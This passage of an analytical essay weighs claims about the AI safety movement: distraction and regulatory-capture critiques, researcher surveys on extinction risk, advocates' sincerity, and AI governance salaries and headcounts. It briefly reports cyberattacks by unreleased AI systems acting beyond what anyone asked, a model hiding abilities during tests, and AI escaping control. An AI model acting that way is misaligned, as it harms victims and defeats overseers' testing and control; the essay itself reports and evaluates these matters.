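Their evidence that safety work has drawn money away from other problems is thin. They cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, a figure from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, but give no total for work on present harms. Even that total wouldn't show what the donors would have funded otherwise. They also informally checked a single day's job listings in August 2025 and found fewer research openings on AI's effects on society at OpenAI and Anthropic.

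As evidence that safety work diverts attention from other harms, critics point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that a funder of safety work had access to an important office. To show that this distracted senators, critics would need evidence that Heinrich or his colleagues then did less about discrimination or lost jobs than they otherwise would have.

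#### A test on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

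The extinction headlines worked as intended. They raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on how people rated immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
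| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the 0.18 rise in the first row remained statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

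This is fairly strong evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make the public complacent about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about politics. The experiments measured public concern, while AlgorithmWatch and *Nature* worry mostly about the agendas of policymakers and funders. A senator with time for one hearing has to choose between two dangers that a survey respondent could rate as equally serious. The experiments also tested one brief exposure to headlines, not years of lobbying, and were run more than two years before Coxon's resignation.

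In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes described the result cautiously, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post from the safety side of the debate, goes further and treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is false. Settling the question for policymakers would require comparing hearings, bills and grants over several years.

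Advocates who want regulation may have a different reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their paper came out before Coxon's post, which moved members of Congress, though it is too early to tell whether the public's interest will last.

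The two agendas also overlap more than they did. The summer's cyberattacks were a present harm with real victims, and they came from AI systems doing things nobody had asked for, which safety advocates had warned about. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the models involved were still unreleased. Rules that apply only when a product reaches the public would have come too late. They quote Amos Toh, a civil liberties lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, who also wants safeguards on how companies use advanced models internally.

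### Voluntary standards in place of law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the most detailed case that safety work can replace regulation. It builds on a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu about how software can reduce the burden of obeying the law. File-sharing programs such as KaZaA, for example, made copyright hard to enforce. Wu called this avoidance and distinguished it from efforts to change the law itself, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technologies meant to protect people can be used both to avoid the law and to change it.

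Their examples of avoidance concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to use encryption to match the advertisements people saw online with what they bought in shops. Neither company had to show the other its customers' identifiable data, so Google could present the arrangement as private while learning more about which advertisements worked. In 2021, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google urged it to prioritize techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices. Google added that a company using these techniques would struggle to give regulators the access to training data that the draft required. The final law did not explicitly exempt such techniques.

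The examples of changing the law bear more directly on AI safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of "if-then commitments", which promise certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached some dangerous level of ability. OpenAI calls its tests "science-backed", and Anthropic says its tests provide "strong evidence". But OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of such tests was "nascent". Anthropic used the same word in 2024 when discussing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review their most advanced models. It gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

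Yew and Judge describe this as a loop. The tests are supposedly rigorous enough to support a voluntary promise but too immature to support a law, so governments should pay for more research on them. That research then makes the voluntary promises look more rigorous.

The companies' two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A test can be good enough to guide a company this year but not settled enough to write into a law meant to last ten years. But a law could require companies to run tests and publish the results without specifying the method. And a test that is too unreliable for a regulator to act on is also weak evidence for a company's claim that its model is safe.

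Government testing can add to the problem. The British government's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, often discloses that it tested a model but not what it found or whether the company acted on the findings. It cites security and intellectual property as reasons. Yew and Judge fear that such institutes could end up reassuring people about private safety practices instead of making AI safe.

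Yew and Judge make similar arguments about open-source AI and alignment. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. Yew and Judge note that a loose definition of "open" benefits large companies such as Meta as well as startups. Alignment means training AI systems to behave as intended. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method has one model check another's answers against written principles. Documents from the European Parliament's archive describe the method as ensuring that the AI follows those rules. Yew and Judge worry that such language lets an automated check replace human oversight and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

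Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Both list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries more broadly that the word "safety" will give harmful AI a "veneer of safety". For example, a hiring system could pass every test of whether it helps people make bioweapons and still reject applicants because of their race.

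Most of this evidence is about companies, not safety advocates. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a related criticism. AI Now saw the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with a US government institute in August 2024 as a sign that industry had persuaded the government to follow the industry's own experts. But much of the industry fought hard against SB 1047, which AI Now considered a narrow bill. This is what one would expect from companies that want voluntary standards to replace laws. Safety advocates, however, campaigned for the bill, so the charge against them has to be that they helped the industry unintentionally, by developing the tests and frameworks that companies then presented as an alternative to laws.

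California eventually regulated despite the voluntary frameworks, when SB 53 made them compulsory for the largest developers. The critics still have a point, because each company writes the framework it must follow.

### The same charge against AI ethics

People who work on AI ethics faced this charge before safety advocates did. In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, whose work Yew and Judge draw on, argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to steer governments away from strict rules and towards self-governance. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) then examined who was funding academics.

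Abdalla and Abdalla compared the technology industry with the tobacco industry. In 1954 American cigarette makers placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguarded public health. They also set up a council to fund independent research. By 1986 the council boasted that it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers, but most of the money had gone to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Documents from lawsuits later revealed the industry's motives. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents for technology companies and do not claim that the companies mean to distort research, but they think the companies' money biases it anyway.

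The Abdallas checked the websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of these, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Nineteen of the 49 had received a grant or award from a large technology company, 14 had not, and 16 had published too little information to tell. The headline figure of 58% is 19 out of the 33 whose funding was known. When they also counted past jobs and graduate funding, 32 of 33, or 97%, had some tie.

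Both percentages are probably too high. A single award on a professor's website was enough for a "yes", but a "no" required a reasonably full CV, so professors without ties were probably more likely to be classed as unclear. If none of the 16 unclear cases had ties, the figures would be 39% and 65%, which are still large. Nothing in the study suggests that companies singled out ethicists for grants, since the share with direct funding was also 58% among professors working on any kind of AI. Abdalla and Abdalla showed that conflicts of interest were common at four elite universities, but they did not show what effect these had, because they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

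They also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with industry ties. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) repeats this as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", which makes a count of 17 commentaries in two general science journals sound like a survey of the field. Its own analysis finds that papers funded by large technology companies get more citations and are more insular. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 14% of authors had ties to Meta, and that one tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of industry funding and collaboration, measured in years. A headcount like the Abdallas' counts someone with one small award the same as someone who has worked with Google for a decade.

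Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer universities to cut most of these ties. They admit that critical research is nearly impossible without access to the companies' systems, so they want laws requiring companies to give independent academics that access. METR also depends on companies for access.

Ethicists and safety advocates face the same accusation, so some writers think they should stop directing it at each other. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that both face opposition from companies and investors who lobby to avoid regulation. It names IBM, Meta and Marc Andreessen, who has called "tech ethics" an enemy.

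### Displaced experts

Some critics think the wrong people are doing safety work. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear systems, for which Cold War analysts established how much risk society would accept. Engineers still judge defence and other safety-critical systems against such thresholds. The paper argues that companies and safety organisations have taken over these decisions for AI and based them on a supposed arms race and speculation about extinction. It calls for military AI to meet the established standards.

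Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the case through satire. In real life, aviation experts spent years studying whether drones would hit passenger jets or fall on people. Greenwood imagines that the United States had instead paid recent graduates and bloggers large sums to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and use drones to exterminate humanity. In this scenario, the aviation experts lose their jobs and drones keep hitting planes. The new "Drone Safety Researchers" live in the same houses and go to the same parties as the drone companies' employees, and they dismiss anyone who asks how the dogs would do this as technically illiterate.

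Greenwood's serious claim is that experienced safety specialists have lost influence to people with less relevant experience. The summer's cyberattacks lend it some support, since isolating a dangerous test from the outside world is a familiar engineering problem and the AI companies handled it badly. But Greenwood would need to count who lost their posts and who replaced them, and offers an analogy instead. Greenwood also blames the loss of influence partly on President Trump's campaign against nonprofits and universities, which safety advocates did not start. The analogy assumes that AI acting against people's wishes is as absurd as a dog with thumbs. That was already a poor comparison when Greenwood published it in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

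Aviation experience would help with some parts of AI safety more than others. An aviation specialist knows how to investigate accidents, set acceptable failure rates and stop a company from assessing its own work. Someone who has spent three years training language models may know better how a model could hide an ability during a test. A competent regulator would want both, and age is a poor guide to how well either person does the job.

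In much of the rest of the essay, Greenwood mocks safety researchers for their facial hair, drug use, sex parties and taste for Harry Potter fan fiction, none of which affects the quality of their evidence. It is fairer to criticize their friendships with company employees, because people find it hard to report failures that could get a friend fired. An evaluator who shares a house with an OpenAI engineer has a conflict of interest when testing OpenAI's models, and should disclose it or let someone else run the test.

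## The case that the advocates are sincere and the critics have interests too

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* on October 15, five weeks after Coxon's resignation. By then commentators had suggested that AI companies might talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, to make people forget about plagiarism and water use, or to get rules that would leave AI to a few well-connected firms. Alexander calls all of these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

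Alexander himself has ties to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former company researchers he cites. He helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might escape human control. But most of Alexander's evidence is public, so readers can check it without trusting him.

### Worry outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence is the survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run four such surveys since 2016, writing to people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. In the 2024 round, Alexander reports, over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He says most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

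Grace gives the survey question in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and its wording has barely changed between rounds. She asks respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each respondent gets one of three versions at random. One leaves the cause and the date open, another specifies that humans cannot control the AI, and the third sets a limit of 100 years. All three cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Grace admits that she can't tell how much of the probability is for extinction itself, and that some respondents wrote in other outcomes. So it would be wrong to say that half of these researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone.

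The 2023 results were similar. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That year Grace wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid respondents $50, and got a response rate of 15%. She says tens of thousands of people did not respond to the 2024 survey, which implies a response rate of at most about 8%. AI Impacts describes the 2024 survey as the largest of its time, but its 2023 survey had about 1,200 more respondents.

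So many people did not answer that the result could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, considered what would follow if they were three times as likely to answer, in a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If half the respondents were worried, only a quarter of all the researchers would be, though that would still be a lot of people.

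Grace has good reasons to think the bias is smaller than that. Her 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. The median answer was also the same, 5%, among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore had no obvious reason to take part out of fear. Some sceptics may still have stayed away on purpose. In 2024 Grace asked people who declined to explain why, and 2 of the 12 who answered objected to how others might use the results, for example to argue for slowing AI down.

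The numbers are uncertain. Grace cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction came out nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in an earlier round of the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the questions invited "baseless speculation" because they did not specify how extinction would happen.

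Another survey, from University College London, gives a very different impression. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). In answer to another question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

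Grace considers this survey weaker than hers and puts its response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. Both figures are correct. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey. It analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). Grace's 15% response rate for her own survey counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer figure to compare with it.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 10% chance. But someone who took that 10% seriously would probably name extinction as their main worry. Many respondents may have given Grace a number that has little effect on how they usually think about AI, or they may expect the danger to be far off. Her survey shows that the fear is common among academics, but not that most of them feel it as strongly as Coxon does.

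Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" goes too far. In Grace's 2023 data, researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%, which supports a weaker claim. In the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 leading researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

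*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the core concepts of AI safety. A safety advocate can conclude that these experts would worry more if they knew more, but a sceptic can reply that most people who spend years studying the danger already feared it when they started.

Opinion may also have changed since 2024, and Alexander expects that a new survey would find more worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Sandle reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier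 AI development. Someone could want that because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, without expecting extinction.

Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger full-time, and Bengio took up the cause the same year. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, given his job at Google, so Bengio is the better example of an outsider.

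### Warnings from before the companies

Alexander's evidence about company leaders is stronger. On October 27, 2013, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity with a group that included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to campaign about it. The record of the discussion is 62 pages long. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time, and OpenAI was not founded until 2015 or Anthropic until 2021.

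By 2017 Amodei worked on OpenAI's small safety team. On a podcast that July, he worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. He later told *The New Yorker*, in an account Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money.

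Amodei's 2026 proposal has much in common with Hedley's plan, so he did not invent the idea to protect Anthropic's lead. Brockman's reaction, if Hedley remembers it correctly, also suggests that a commercially minded executive saw no profit in coordination. But OpenAI was then a small laboratory with no dominant position to protect. A market leader has more to gain from an agreement that keeps everyone at the same pace.

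Sam Altman also warned about AI ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. In February 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that the personal website *AI xrisk* quotes.

These records make it hard to believe that the leaders made up their fear to sell shares. After Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, many people called his post "fear marketing" for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) replied that influential people in the field, including Hinton and Elon Musk, had given similar odds for years.

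Critics can still question the timing, because a person can hold a belief for years and choose a convenient moment to act on it. Amodei already feared superintelligence in 2013, but he first called for a slowdown in September 2026, when Anthropic was ahead. Whether his reasons for the change are sound depends on the evidence about AI, not on his earlier fears.

### Would the plot make sense?

The distraction story makes the least business sense of those Alexander lists. A company would hardly tell senators that its product might kill them just to make them forget about plagiarism, since that invites much heavier regulation than a copyright dispute does. A plot would also need many people to keep quiet. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, according to Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). If the fear were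 an act, any of them who knew could expose it.

Companies sometimes do foolish things, so a plan can be foolish and still have been tried. A more serious problem for Alexander is that regulatory capture doesn't require a plot, as Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists show. Even if Bengio supported a licensing law only because he fears extinction, Anthropic could gain customers if the law drove out a smaller rival.

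Alexander's evidence therefore works well against people such as Sacks, who called the warnings staged. It hardly affects the argument of the R Street Institute, which had already accepted that many safety advocates are sincere. Alexander treats regulatory capture as the most popular cynical story, but his evidence about beliefs refutes only the version in which the companies are lying.

### What people gave up

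Some researchers have risked a lot of money to speak freely. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. According to Alexander, this could have cost him $2 million in equity. That May, after journalists reported the threat to cancel departing employees' equity, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel what they had already earned. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the money, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

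The evidence about Coxon is thinner. Alexander writes that he was "likely" giving up millions of dollars, but gives no exact amount. Technology companies usually grant equity in instalments over about four years, and employees who leave keep what they have already received. A researcher who leaves 18 months into a four-year grant worth $4 million would lose $2.5 million and keep $1.5 million, so they would still gain if the company's shares did well. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so he probably gave up some Anthropic equity, though the amount depends on the terms of his contract.

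Someone who was faking fear for the money would be unlikely to start by risking $2 million. That is ten years' pay at $200,000, the top of the range in the governance job listing on the effective altruism website. Recognition may also be a reward. *Time* put Kokotajlo on its 2024 list of the most influential people in AI, and Coxon was a little-known researcher before appearing on national television. Neither could have been sure of this in advance, and it would be odd to give up so much money mainly for the chance of it. But recognition can keep people in a cause after they join it.

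Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, where METR began as a project. He later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He has no OpenAI salary to protect, but he has spent years working in a field that becomes more important when people share his fear.

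The sacrifices of people who left are weak evidence of the sincerity of those who stayed, such as Amodei and Hubinger, who could become much richer when Anthropic lists its shares. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Coxon that gives some evidence about them. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. If the fear were marketing, they would probably sound alarmed in public and calm among colleagues. This is one former employee's account, but Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed that its staff "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone.

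None of this rules out bias, and a sacrifice can even make it worse, because someone who has risked most of their savings for a belief would find it painful to discover that it was wrong. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone. His refusal to sign is good evidence that he believes this, but it isn't evidence that 80% is a sensible estimate.

### The critics' interests

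People who dismiss the danger can profit from their views too. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If a stake in an AI company discredits Amodei's fear, it should discredit LeCun's calm too. Examining both men's arguments would be more sensible.

In an analysis published in the newsletter *Model Republic* on September 25, Johnston examined who was behind the attacks on safety advocates after Coxon's resignation. He has a stake in the answer because he belongs to the movement under attack. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. OpenAI had subpoenaed the group in 2025 for information that included its funding.

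He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had been around for some time, but each became much more common after Coxon resigned and again around the time of Amodei's essay.

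Johnston found that much of the material came from overlapping groups of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives working for them. The accounts included those of Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two advocacy groups with industry ties, the *All-In* podcast, and Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

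Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He also concedes that some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and that a few left-wing commentators thought the companies were exaggerating the danger. He still claims that the accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

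Johnston's evidence shows that many prominent critics had money or political power at stake. It is weaker evidence of coordination, as Thayer's thread about Coxon's supporters was, because people who share a view follow each other and react to the same news. He also began by searching for the attacks, so he can describe who made them but not how many other users agreed. Running the same searches on accounts that spread Coxon's warning would show whether the critics were unusually well connected.

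Johnston's links are firmer than Thayer's in one respect, because some of the accounts belong to organisations that exist to influence AI policy. But a group that openly campaigns against regulation isn't hiding its aims when it posts against it. Secret payments to supposedly independent commentators would be much worse. Johnston suspects, but has not shown, that some tabloid articles "may have been planted".

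Unlike his other eight lines of attack, the argument that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation is an ordinary policy position, and Dickinson defends a version of it at length. A lobbyist may repeat it for money, but a legislator can judge it by asking whether the victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could identify the company responsible, prove its fault and recover their losses in court.

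## How well AI governance work pays and how hard it is to enter

AI governance jobs vary widely in pay, though safety advocates and their critics each accuse the other side of being motivated by money. Compliance professionals at American companies, many of whom entered the field because their employer added AI to their existing job, usually earn more than researchers at nonprofits. Nonprofit fellowships pay less and reject nearly all applicants.

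### Compliance work

The most complete pay figures come from the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) is based on a survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025. Respondents who worked only on AI governance had a median salary of $151,800, compared with $123,000 for those who worked only on privacy and $169,700 for those who did both. The best-paid groups were in the technology sector, where the median was $205,000 for legal and compliance staff and $221,000 for people in technical AI governance roles.

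Location affects pay more than the choice between privacy and AI. The infographic for the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025) puts median base pay at $190,000 in North America, about 70% higher than the $112,000 in Europe. The middle half of North American respondents earned between $123,000 and $221,000. People who took on responsibilities beyond their main field earned 16% more than those who didn't. But employers tend to give new responsibilities to people they already value, so a privacy officer can't count on a raise of that size for taking on AI work.

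The IAPP sells training and certificates to the people it surveys, so it gains if they believe a certificate raises their pay. It reports in an infographic that holders of its AI governance certificate earn 26% more than people with no certificate. Kanthasamy and Jones caution that such figures do not prove cause and effect, but conclude that employees with more qualifications "tend to be more valuable to their organizations". Their data can't show this. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, leaving at most about 370 without one for comparison.

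Geography alone could produce the whole 26%. Suppose everyone in North America earned $190,000 and everyone in Europe earned $112,000, with or without a certificate. If 75% of certificate holders lived in North America but only 30% of people without certificates did, the holders would still earn 26% more on average.

British figures from the recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) also show a premium for AI work over privacy work, but not for lawyers. In central London, an AI governance manager earns £100,000 to £130,000 and a privacy manager £80,000 to £120,000. AI lawyers and privacy lawyers both earn £100,000 to £150,000. Across the UK, the salary range starts at £75,000 for AI lawyers and £85,000 for privacy lawyers.

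Barclay Simpson makes money by filling these jobs, so it has an interest similar to the IAPP's. Its bonus figures may also come from only seven people. It reports that 14% of AI governance professionals got no bonus, 43% got up to 10% of salary, 14% got 11–20%, and 29% got 21–30%. Those percentages match one, three, one and two people out of seven.

Employers are not acting as if the staff shortage the IAPP describes were severe. In Barclay Simpson's survey, 94% of employers planned raises of only 1% to 4% for their privacy and AI governance staff over the next year. A company that badly needed such staff would normally offer more money. Sentinella and colleagues found that 23.5% of organisations had trouble finding qualified AI professionals, so most did not list it as a problem. Laws that require audits or risk assessments could change this by increasing demand.

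Compliance work pays well, at least in North America. This gives little support to the claim that activists got rich by spreading fear, because most compliance workers handle ordinary legal duties and came from jobs that already paid well.

### Nonprofits, evaluators and government offices

Newcomers to nonprofit work often start with a fellowship, a temporary post that combines training with research or policy work. Donors fund many of these. The think tank GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington (*Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*; *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) offers up to 45 places in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. The Horizon fellowship places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your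 Tech Career* lists the fellowship's pay.

| Fellowship | Pay as advertised | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | £12,000 for three months | £48,000 |
| GovAI, Washington | $21,000 for three months | $84,000 |
| IAPS fellow | $18,000 for three months | $72,000 |
| IAPS senior fellow | $24,000 for three months | $96,000 |
| Horizon junior fellow | $78,000 salary | $78,000 |
| Horizon fellow | $130,000 salary | $130,000 |
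| Horizon senior fellow | $190,000 or more | $190,000 or more |

IAPS adds $3,000 for fellows based in Washington or London, and Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits. GovAI's London stipend works out at less than the £60,000 that a junior AI governance analyst in the same city can expect from a company. Any of these is a decent income for a recent graduate, but some fellows could earn much more elsewhere. One IAPS fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, had been Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army, and a former official of that rank could probably earn far more than $96,000 a year.

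Longer-term posts pay better. GovAI hires research fellows on two-year contracts and expects them to have substantial research experience, according to its *Research Fellow* page. A 2026 listing on the job site data.org, *Research Fellow*, advertised the post at $134,500 to $170,000. An older GovAI advertisement, *Research Fellows*, offered £60,000 to £80,000 to people living in Oxford. A company outside London would pay an AI governance manager £90,000 to £120,000, according to Barclay Simpson's figures.

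Other think tanks offer a fairer test of whether safety money has inflated salaries. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank in Washington, starts its pay scale for AI fellows at $75,000 to $115,000 and asks for two to six years of experience at the junior level. GovAI's range begins well above that, and the technical governance job on the effective altruism website starts at $120,000. This is a sample of only two or three advertisements, and the jobs may demand different skills, but they suggest that someone who wants to work at a think tank can earn more in AI safety than in technology policy in general.

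Evaluators such as METR compete with AI companies for engineers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the average computer science PhD student gets about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. An evaluator that paid academic wages would have trouble keeping anyone OpenAI would hire.

The highest nonprofit pay on offer is for people who work inside the US government. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, lists salaries of $170,000 to over $200,000 for fellows with as little as two years' relevant experience, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Both work full-time on AI security in executive branch offices. The main federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, so a senior fellow can earn at least $50,000 more than a career official on that scale.

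Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the programme as a response to an "urgent shortage" of government staff with the right expertise. The shortage may well be real, since the same people could work at security firms or AI companies. But these salaries are the best evidence in the nonprofit world for the critics' claim that the career is lucrative.

### How many people do this work

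Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that the equivalent of about 500 full-time employees worked on non-technical AI safety, such as policy, governance and advocacy, and about 600 on technical research. The IAPP's salary survey had more than three times as many respondents as his estimate for non-technical work.

He used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations. He then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and made what he calls an "intuitive guess" about how many staff worked on safety. He posted two versions of the result, one with 489 people at 45 organisations and the other with 500 at 49, though the second version's table still lists the original 45.

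The table leaves out Horizon, IAPS and the policy staff at Anthropic, so the total is probably too low for safety work narrowly defined. But it also includes organisations that critics would hardly call part of a safety lobby, such as the AI Now Institute (15 people), which accuses the industry of using safety to avoid regulation, and government bodies (85 people, 50 of them at the European AI Office). McAleese labels only nine of the organisations as advocacy groups, with 79 staff between them. That is a small number for the "industrial complex" that David Sacks describes, though a small group can still have a lot of influence.

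There are also few evaluators. In McAleese's table of technical organisations, METR has 31 people, Apollo Research 19, and the British government's AI Security Institute 50.

McAleese puts growth in non-technical work at about 30% a year. But his method assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, so it overstates the field's early size and understates its growth. His estimates of 100 people in 2022 and 500 in 2025 give a faster rate, about 71% a year, but some of that increase comes from organisations he missed the first time and found later. Recent growth was probably between the two rates.

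### Getting in

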